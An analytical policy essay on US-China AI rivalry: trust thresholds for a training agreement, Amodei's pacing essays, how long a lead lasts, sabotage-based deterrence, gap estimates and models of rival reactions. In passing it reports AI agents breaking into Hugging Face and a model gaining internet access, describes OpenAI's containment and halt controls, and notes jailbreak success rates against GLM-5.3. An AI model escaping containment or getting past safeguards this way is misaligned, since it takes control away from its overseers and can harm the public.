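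These numbers describe different events, since an AI can seek power without getting it, humanity can lose control without dying out, and the report on Opus 4.6 concerned a single model. Still, they give a rough idea of what the trust calculation implies. If the winner of a race had a 5 percent chance of losing control, a country would need to be 90 percent sure that its rival was holding back. At 15 percent, it would need to be 74 percent sure. A government that thought China was as likely as not to be racing would be too unsure to hold back in either case, but both thresholds allow more doubt than one under which a 5 percent chance of cheating is too much.

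The calculation assumes that mutual restraint removes the danger completely, but companies could still lose control of AI that they built slowly, or of systems that an agreement didn't cover. Misalignment would hardly affect the case for a hard line if a race raised the chance of losing control from 14 percent to 15 percent, but it could easily be the deciding factor if a race raised that chance from 2 percent to 15 percent. The experts' figures don't distinguish between these two cases.

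## Whether a state can stay hawkish and still guard against misalignment

Some people fear both Chinese domination and losing control of AI, and think one policy can guard against both. They argue that a country well ahead of its rival can slow down when AI becomes dangerous without being overtaken, so a hard line on China would leave more time for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a leading defender of this view. He has called for tighter chip controls and has asked the whole industry to slow down.

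### How a lead buys time

Amodei explained the idea in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making its AI safe and still be first. If the United States and China were level, each would have to worry both that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate.

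He thought a state could get ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he put more hope in export controls. He admitted the plan might be futile.

A simple calculation gives the amount of time a lead can buy. Suppose American AI is g months ahead and China advances at a fraction v of normal American speed. If American companies slow to a fraction r of their normal speed, the gap shrinks by v − r months every month. They can keep this up for g / (v − r) months before China draws level. By then, they will have postponed dangerous AI by

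delay = g × (1 − r) / (v − r)

If China moves at normal American speed, v is 1 and the delay equals the lead, whether the Americans stop completely or only slow down. If export controls held China to three-quarters of that speed, the same lead would go further:

| American lead and response | Delay with China at full speed | Delay with China at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| **12 months, companies stop** | 12 months | 16 months |
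| **12 months, companies go at half speed** | 12 months | 24 months |
| **3 months, companies stop** | 3 months | 4 months |
| **3 months, companies go at half speed** | 3 months | 6 months |

A three-month lead would cover six months of safety work only in the last case, where the controls work well and the companies slow down without stopping. If China stole a finished American model, the lead would almost disappear overnight. But a rival that advanced mainly by copying American models would slow down when the American companies did, so the lead would last longer.

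### Amodei's essays of 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

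The essay also called for binding rules at home. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. In 2025 he had told ChinaTalk that people who favored a pause should first produce much stronger evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

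He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now had capable models to study. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Without that third step, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) reports the argument in *The Race to What?*. This is the case where v is 1 in the formula.

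Amodei seems open to a mutual, verifiable slowdown. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he wished American companies had as much time as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was predicting. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, he answered that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with geopolitical adversaries, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. He also warned about everyone racing "so fast that there's no guardrails", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

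His objection at Davos was about enforcement, so reliable inspections would answer it, but he has never sounded confident that they are achievable. In 2025 he guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer and said the world should seize that 10 percent. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wanted talks with China on safety, with no loosening of US export controls.

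### Whether the two warnings fit together

Critics with very different politics think Amodei contradicts himself. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) argued that his own reasoning explains why a slowdown is nearly impossible. Leavy (2026) objected from the hawkish side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard, who accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, sees a deeper problem in how Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of governments when he discusses China.

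The two warnings describe different possible futures, so someone who doesn't know which is coming can consistently fear both. If people can control advanced AI, it matters a great deal who does, but if they can't, it matters more whether anyone builds it at all. Amodei raises both concerns about China in a passage Bauschard quotes, saying that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily.

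Amodei writes that American companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run, but the same essay describes the Hugging Face break-in and milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American developers were as likely as Chinese ones to lose control of their AI systems, an American lead would protect the country from Chinese domination, but it would reduce the danger from misalignment only if Americans used the lead to be more careful than they are now.

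A state can consistently want to guard against both rival states and misaligned AI, but some precautions against one danger make the other worse. Bars on a bedroom window, for example, keep burglars out but can trap the family in a fire.

### Which hawkish measures survive

Hawkish measures differ in the same way.

| Measure | Effect on the danger of being overtaken | Effect on the danger of losing control | Does it survive the misalignment argument? |
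|---|---|---|---|
| **Protecting model weights from theft** | Lowers it | Lowers it | Yes |
| **Chip export controls** | Lower it | Lower it if the leader spends the extra time on safety, but may raise it if the rival cuts corners to catch up | Only if the leader uses the time |
| **Subsidies for speed** | Lower it unless the rival matches them | Raise it | Mostly not |
| **Weakening safety rules** | Lowers it a little | Raises it | No |
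| **Refusing all mutual limits** | Avoids being cheated | Raises it by ruling out a joint slowdown | No, although refusing limits that nobody can check does |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without the expense of building it. Theft would wipe out a lead and could also put a dangerous model in the hands of people who would remove its safeguards. Security that keeps thieves out can also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. The main drawback is that secrecy tends to spread, and Rendall and colleagues list it as one of the ways a race makes loss of control more likely. But a company can keep its weights secret and still publish its safety methods. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for the Chinese developer DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

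Export controls are harder to judge. They are attractive because they can widen a lead without making anyone in the leading country hurry. Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Amodei conceded in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. On that timeline, the controls would need to work for only a few years. But they do nothing about misalignment by themselves, because a country can also use a longer lead to build dangerous AI with less fear of competition.

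Subsidies for faster AI development use up the time that a lead provides. If the rival matches them, both countries reach dangerous AI sooner and neither gains. Subsidies for better security or research on control would not have this effect.

Weakening safety rules is the hardest measure to defend. In 2025 Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down with legislation. His remedy was to build a lead large enough that America could slow down and still stay ahead. A government that tightens chip controls but drops rules such as mandatory testing wastes the time it gains, because those rules are one of the main ways it can make companies use that time for safety.

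Refusing every mutual limit has a similar flaw. Once a country's lead runs out, only an agreement can extend its slowdown without letting the rival pass. Even before then, an American slowdown does little about accidents in Chinese laboratories. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* made this objection to the June essay, arguing that risks as large as those Amodei describes need rules that reach beyond one group of countries.

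A hawkish state can still insist on inspections. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Such tools could let two countries that distrust each other slow down together. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes both work on verification and measures to extend the American lead, to allow more time to manage the risks.

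### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The position assumes that a country with time to spare will use it for safety. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can spend its entire lead on precautions because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. But real companies gain from a wider margin, which brings them more customers and investors.

American companies also compete with each other. Suppose they are 12 months ahead of China, but the leading company is only 2 months ahead of the next. It can't slow down for 12 months on its own, because the other American company would overtake it after 2. The companies can use the full national lead only if they slow down together.

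Amodei played down this problem at Davos. SmarterX reported him saying that if America stopped selling chips to China, the remaining contest would be "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out". In the September essay he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. A law would work better than goodwill because all American developers would have to obey it. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

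Investors are another obstacle. Amodei said in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that proposing even a slight slowdown put "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was "very concerned" about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would change much, because the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are backed by government penalties.

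Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Both claims are plausible, but the second is a problem for his plan, because a company that pulls ahead to set a good example also pushes its competitors to move faster.

OpenAI has provided better evidence that a leading company can stop. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). On September 12, Altman agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Eight days later, after a research model had gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable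 models until October 1.

OpenAI described its second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company stopped without a treaty and resumed with stronger safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models constantly test the barriers around it. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

But the two pauses lasted 25 days in all, and the first was partial, whereas Amodei wants to gain a year or two. Both also came after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a visible accident gives managers a reason to stop that they can explain to investors. A company would find it hardest to stop for many months because of a danger that was not yet visible.

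The American government has shown even less interest in using up a lead this way. Trump treated the lead as something to preserve when he objected to new guardrails in September, and Bessent has used it as leverage. In May, Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

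The United States could use leverage over China instead of using up its lead on a slowdown at home, but this works only if China can get something it wants in return. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to push for a mutual deal. Amodei's plan to negotiate while keeping export controls in place would be hard to reconcile with that argument, since China would be slowing down while already behind, with no prospect of catching up.

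Some Chinese developers already feel this way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year. Liu felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's post is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but an American lead is unlikely to slow Chinese researchers who distrust the companies that hold it.

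How likely must a leader be to spend its lead before export controls make loss of control less likely? Suppose six extra months of safety work would cut the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 5. Suppose also that the controls push China into hurrying, which adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk. If q is the probability that American companies actually use the time for safety, the controls reduce the risk of losing control only when

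5 × q > 2

so q must be above 40 percent. If China's reaction added 4 points, q would have to be above 80 percent. These figures are invented, and a government might still want the controls as protection against Chinese domination. But it could not then claim that they also made AI safer.

The 5-point figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much an extra six months would help. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the extra research cut the risk by only 1 point, controls that added 2 points would make loss of control more likely, even if the companies used all the time they had gained.

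### Slowing down under threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a hawkish policy that does not depend on the leading country's restraint. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs, and go as far as bombing its data centers. The threat should deter all the great powers, including the United States, from an all-out race. The strategy also includes keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and building more chips at home.

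This policy assumes hostility and does not depend on trust. It could also restrain a leader that did not want to slow down, whereas Amodei's plan can do that only with new laws.

The main objection is that governments may not be able to tell when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but a data center that is about to produce superintelligence can look like any other. Suppose rivals watch 50 large training runs in a year, one of which is an attempt at domination. If they recognize the dangerous run 90 percent of the time and mistake a harmless one for it 10 percent of the time, they can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about five of every six alarms would be false. Acting on them could start a war. Waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, especially if AI were improving itself quickly. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a nuclear power would attack over apparently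 harmless activity, which makes the threat of attack weaker still.

Defenders can answer that nuclear deterrence also worked despite some ambiguity, and that a cyberattack that delays a training run by a month is much less dangerous than an air strike. Sabotage need not succeed every time, as long as it makes a secret rush to build superintelligence unattractive. Inspections would also help by showing rivals which data centers they can safely ignore.

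Deterrence also conflicts with the plan to build a large lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to building AI that matches human abilities. A large lead therefore gives the leader time for safety work only if the rival lets it keep that lead.

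## What each mistake costs and how the rival reacts

The case for a hard line as insurance used two invented figures, 100 units of harm from a missed threat (L) and 5 from a false alarm (C). If a false alarm did 50 units of harm instead, the action threshold, C / (C + L), would rise from 4.8 percent to 33 percent. A government that saw a 10 percent chance of cheating should then sign the draft agreement, whereas it should refuse under the original figures.

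| Harm from a false alarm | Threshold if a missed threat does 20 units of harm | Threshold if it does 100 | Threshold if it does 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 units** | 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| **20 units** | 50% | 17% | 2.0% |
| **50 units** | 71% | 33% | 4.8% |

People who agree completely about China's intentions can therefore want opposite policies. If they all put the chance of cheating at 10 percent, suspicion is the better policy only if a false alarm does less than one-ninth as much harm as a missed threat. Much of the dispute over the hawkish tilt is about these harms. Hawks tend to assume that the harm from trusting a rival would be permanent and the harm from suspecting it would be small, and neither assumption is obviously true.

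### How far behind China is

Most public estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison roughly measures how far apart the two countries are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Customers could already use the model through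 Moonshot's own service on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days.

Most other estimates of the gap are larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the hacking skills of the same model and of GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, did the same for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also calculated an average gap across all skills.

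| Models | Skills | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | General | April 2026 | About 8 |
| **Best open-weight models, on average** | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| **GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| **GLM-5.3** | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | General | December 2026 | 3 |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) cited a test of front-end coding when it reported that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model released in July, had "all but erased" the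 American lead. A joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found the same model significantly worse than the best models at hacking.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, so open models can lag for reasons unrelated to nationality. Some Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, keep some or all of their models closed, as Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models. The gap could also change quickly. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months.

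A Chinese government that cheated on the draft agreement would have to close a gap of three to eight months before it could get ahead. If the agreement froze American AI while a secret Chinese program advanced at normal American speed, a year of undetected cheating would put China four to nine months ahead. Having to hide the program, or having fewer chips, would reduce that lead. The harm from a missed threat therefore depends on what a country could do with a lead of several months.

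### Whether a lead of months would be decisive

The main reason to think it would be is that AI might rapidly improve itself. Suppose the ability of AI systems doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because better systems speed up AI research. A second country follows the same path three months behind. After nine months, the leader's AI is four times as capable as at the start and the follower's is twice as capable. Less than three months later, the leader's is 32 times as capable as at the start and the follower's is not yet four times as capable, so the leader's AI is now more than eight times as capable as the follower's. If every doubling took six months, a three-month lead would never make the leader's AI more than about 1.4 times as capable.

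Graylin considers this a "false narrative" that has led Washington to overspend and focus too heavily on controlling chips. He argues that intelligence alone does not produce breakthroughs, because researchers also need data, tools and experiments, and experiments take time. A system with an IQ of a million would still know very little if it had only watched game shows. This is a good objection to the claim that superintelligence would quickly produce new weapons or materials. It is weaker for software and hacking, where an AI system can run experiments in seconds without a laboratory.

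He also points out that followers can catch up cheaply. By his estimate, Americans spend more than $1 trillion a year on AI and Chinese companies $50 billion to $80 billion, yet Chinese models score within 2 or 3 percent of American ones on benchmarks. A permanent lead therefore looks unlikely under present conditions. But followers benefit from published research and access to the leader's products, and a country that meant to dominate others would presumably cut off both.

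The slow spread of new technology through an economy is another reason to doubt that months matter. James Lindsay, who interviewed Graylin, compared AI to electricity and doubted that anyone had "won the electricity race". According to Graylin, China's "AI Plus" plan aims to bring AI into 70 percent of industry in four or five years and 90 percent in nine or ten. A country that got a model three months late would lose little on that timetable.

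*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, agrees that China could make large productivity gains even if its best models lagged, but finds no clear evidence that China is better at putting AI to use. In a July 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A March 2025 survey found almost no difference, and Microsoft estimated later that year that 15 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26 percent in the United States. China had five times as many factory robots in 2024, while the United States was well ahead in cloud computing. For the insurance argument, who is ahead matters less than how quickly the benefits arrive, because a slower pace gives a country that falls behind more time to respond.

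Slow diffusion offers less protection against attack. A factory has to reorganize before it gains much from AI, but a hacker can use a new model the day it comes out. The best recent example of what a short lead is worth comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, no other model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which could build such attacks too. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

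A lead of about five months in one of the most dangerous skills gave defenders a head start and then ran out. This is only modest evidence that a country can recover from being behind, because Anthropic used its lead for defense. A government that spent five months breaking into a rival's power grids and military networks might have done much longer-lasting damage.

Nobody knows whether a lead of months would be decisive, so the estimate of L should include that uncertainty. Suppose permanent domination would do 100 units of harm and recoverable exploitation would do 10. If there is a 10 percent chance that the lead proves decisive, L is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10, or 19. If a false alarm still does 5 units of harm, the threshold is 21 percent. If the chance of a decisive lead is 50 percent, L is 55 and the threshold is 8 percent. Hawks therefore have to argue that a short lead has a substantial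 chance of being decisive, but they don't have to prove that it would be.

### What a needless hard line costs

The most serious harm from a false alarm may be that the resulting race makes losing control of AI more likely. The race could also waste a great deal of money. CSIS warns that the United States has staked much of its economy on one path, which depends on expensive chips, huge data centers and ever larger models. Excluding investment in information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, so a fall in the value of AI companies could hurt many people besides their shareholders.

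Companies build data centers mainly because they expect to make money from them, and they would build many of them even if China had no AI industry. The cost of a false alarm therefore includes only the extra spending caused by suspicion of China, and nobody has a good estimate of that amount.

The effect on the rival is the hardest harm to estimate. A hard line may lead a country that would have kept to mutual restraint to abandon it.

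### Spirals and deterrence

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of how a rival responds to pressure in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but the security dilemma leads each to arm against the other. Each takes the other's weapons as proof of aggression because it assumes its own are obviously defensive. Both end up more hostile and less safe. People who favor this model usually have the First World War in mind.

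In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and watches for weakness. If a peaceful state makes concessions, the aggressor concludes that it can take more, which may lead to a war that firmness would have prevented. The standard example is Hitler's Germany in the 1930s.

| | The rival mainly wants safety | The rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **A hard line** | Creates the hostility it was meant to guard against | Deters the rival |
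| **Restraint** | Reassures the rival | Invites the rival to take more |

The spiral and deterrence models have opposite implications for the same policy. Under the spiral model, American chip controls convince Chinese leaders that Washington wants to keep their country weak, so they work harder on military AI. Under the deterrence model, dropping the controls would convince them that Washington gives way under pressure. Jervis concluded that neither model fits every conflict, and that people who argue over which one to use mostly disagree about what the rival wants.

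### When the probability depends on the choice

The formula for the action threshold assumes that the chance of the rival being hostile stays the same whatever the government does. Both of Jervis's models contradict this assumption, and the formula gives absurd results when it fails. In the formula's simplest form, the expected harm of refusing to sign is (1 − p) × C, because only a needless refusal counts as a mistake. Suppose C is 5 units, and refusing raises the chance that the rival is hostile from 10 percent to 60 percent. The expected harm of refusing then falls from 4.5 units to 2, so the formula rates a hard line as less harmful when it provokes more hostility.

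To avoid this, the government has to count the harm that a hostile rival does even to a country on its guard, for example through an arms race or a crisis over Taiwan. Call this harm H. The government also needs two probabilities instead of one: r, the chance that the rival is hostile if the government refuses, and s, the chance that it is hostile if the government signs. The comparison becomes

harm of refusing = r × H + (1 − r) × C

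harm of signing = s × L

With C at 5, H at 40 and L at 100, the better choice depends heavily on how the rival reacts:

| How the rival reacts | Chance of hostility after a refusal | Chance of hostility after signing | Harm of refusing | Harm of signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reaction** | 10% | 10% | 8.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| **Suspicion creates hostility** | 40% | 10% | 19 | 10 | Sign |
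| **Restraint invites exploitation** | 10% | 30% | 8.5 | 30 | Refuse |
| **Both effects occur** | 40% | 30% | 19 | 30 | Refuse |

If signing leaves a 10 percent chance of hostility, refusing is no longer the better choice once it raises the chance to a little over 14 percent. Analysts would be very unlikely to detect such a small increase in relations between two great powers. The last row, however, shows that hawks can be right to take a hard line even when it makes an enemy, if restraint would be exploited often enough and the government is much worse off when a hostile rival catches it unprepared.

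The government needs to know how hostile China would become under each policy it is considering. An estimate of how hostile China is today is not enough, because that hostility already reflects China's reaction to years of American policy.

### How China has reacted so far

Critics of American policy cite China's drive to make its own chips more often than any other reaction. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek had to invent cheaper ways to train AI because it could buy only weakened American chips. He also described a large model that one of China's biggest food delivery companies trained entirely on 50,000 chips from China's Huawei. He estimated that the model was a few months behind American ones and said it "changes the equation" for a policy of denying chips to China.

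These examples show that Chinese companies adapted but do not show that the controls caused the drive for self-reliance. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips. The controls may have made the effort more urgent. Graylin himself attributes DeepSeek's success partly to Xi Jinping's limits on automated trading, which left the hedge fund behind the company with idle chips, and to American visa restrictions, which kept talented students in China.

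Controls can also speed up Chinese chipmaking while slowing Chinese AI. Ahmed lists export controls among the pressures that might widen the gap to nine months. Seeking self-reliance doesn't necessarily signal hostility, since a country that feared only for its supplies would also want its own chips. But self-reliance does make an American threat to cut off chips less effective.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain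 freely exportable. The draft looks like a reply in kind to the American controls, as the spiral model would predict, but a government might have written much the same draft to prevent misuse, to keep valuable technology at home or to have something to trade away in negotiations.

Chinese officials and experts say that American suspicion is doing harm. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a September article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, collects several such statements. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and that safety and long-term risks could be "pushed aside". He also objected to using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages". After Amodei proposed a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, the Foreign Ministry condemned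 "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

People caught in a spiral would talk like this, but so would an ambitious government that wanted its rival to drop its guard. State media also choose which experts to quote. Ma's confidence could be a bluff, like China's claim before trade talks that it didn't need Nvidia's H20 chip. DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu's post is perhaps more revealing, because Liu was not speaking for the government. But one engineer's resentment does not show what Chinese leaders would do about a treaty.

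There is even less evidence about how China would respond to restraint. Graylin dismisses the idea that China would race ahead if America slowed down, because China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States or Europe. China's Cyberspace Administration has checked more than 700 models before release. But those checks cover political messages as well as safety, and they help the Communist Party keep control at home. Obeying a limit on training would be much harder, because China would be giving up a possible advantage over a foreign rival. No one can observe what China would have done if Washington had never restricted chips, either, so the size of either effect in the table is a matter of judgment.

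### Planning for the possible or the probable

Some hawks would answer that a government does not need to estimate any of this, because a prudent state prepares for the worst. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) argues that this idea divides realist scholars of international relations. Neorealism, the version associated with Kenneth Waltz, holds that the mere possibility of conflict determines what states do. In what Brooks calls postclassical realism, states respond to how probable a conflict is, and will accept some military risk when the danger is low and the economic gains are large.

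Neorealists give two reasons to plan for the worst case besides the uncertainty about intentions that Rosato stresses: war can destroy a state, and only a state's own defenses reliably protect it. Brooks accepts that these are reasons for caution but denies that they force a rational state to ignore probabilities. He argues that neorealism predicts constant suspicion only because it assumes that states are extremely fearful.

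Both ways of thinking appear in the case for a hawkish AI policy. The action threshold is calculated from probabilities, so anyone who relies on it has to accept evidence that China is less dangerous than they thought. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort, despite his own doubts, is closer to planning for what is possible.

A state that plans for the worst case by always putting immediate military safety first may neglect the economy that pays for its future defense. Brooks cites North Korea, and the Soviet Union until the mid-1980s, as states that made this choice. The opposite choice can also go badly, as it did for Britain, which favored its economy over its armed forces in the mid-1930s. In AI, chip controls cost American companies sales that could have paid for research on better chips.

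Brooks suggests that neorealist states may be following a rule called minimax, choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, regardless of how likely that result is. He also considers Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which predicts that people will value cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero much more than cutting it from 20 percent to 10. If that is why governments plan for the worst, they are showing a known bias rather than following a rule of prudence.

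The minimax rule becomes erratic when every option could end in disaster. Suppose the worst result of signing the draft agreement is domination by the rival, at 100 units of harm, and the worst result of refusing is a race that ends in loss of control. Under the rule, a government that puts loss of control at 150 units has to sign even if the rival is almost certain to cheat, while one that puts it at 90 has to refuse even if the rival is almost certain to comply. If a government instead weighs outcomes by their probability, and sees a 1 percent chance that refusing leads to loss of control, raising the harm from 90 to 150 adds only 0.6 units to the expected harm of refusing. If a rival that cheated might also lose control of its AI, the worst result could be the same either way, and the rule would not favor either option.

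The same thing happens with preventive war. Brooks observes that realists who assume the worst about rising powers tend to favor weakening them early, while those who think in probabilities support an attack only if later aggression is likely enough to justify a war. But war is itself a worst case, so assuming the worst gives a government reasons both to bomb a rival's data center and, if the rival has nuclear weapons, to leave it alone for fear of retaliation. The government can choose between these only by asking how likely each disaster is.

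## How researchers try to tell bias from sound caution

A government that weighs each disaster by its probability needs accurate probabilities, and researchers can't tell from its policies whether it has them. A biased official and a prudent one may refuse the same agreement. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what officials believe or create situations in which bias and prudence lead to different choices.

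### Why the choice alone reveals so little

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with a film star looking for a date. He knows that only 2 percent of women would welcome his advances, but he thinks a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap that he would approach a woman even if his chance were only 1 percent. He therefore approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98 percent of the time. Onlookers might conclude that he overestimates his charms, although his estimate is correct.

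McKay and Efferson use such cases to criticize error management theory. They argue that predicting a lean toward the less harmful mistake adds nothing to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. A perfectly rational person would lean the same way. Error management theory is new only if it includes the claim that people also hold distorted beliefs, and cautious behavior can't establish that.

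The evidence in the dispute over AI policy has the same gap. The insurance argument rests on expected utility and doesn't depend on distorted beliefs, whereas in Kahneman and Renshon's theory the beliefs themselves are distorted. A list of hawkish American policies is compatible with both, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Even a simple model allows many routes to the same choice. In McKay and Efferson's, people become more likely to take a precaution if they raise their estimate of the danger, their estimate of how unequal the two mistakes are, or their confidence that the mistakes are unequal at all. Suppose three ministers reject the draft agreement on AI training for these different reasons:

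| | Chance that the rival would cheat | Harm of a missed threat compared with a false alarm | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First minister** | 60% | The same | 50% |
| **Second minister** | 10% | 20 times as bad | 4.8% |
| **Third minister** | 10% | 39 times as bad if a short lead in AI is decisive, the same if not, with even odds (20 times on average) | 4.8% |

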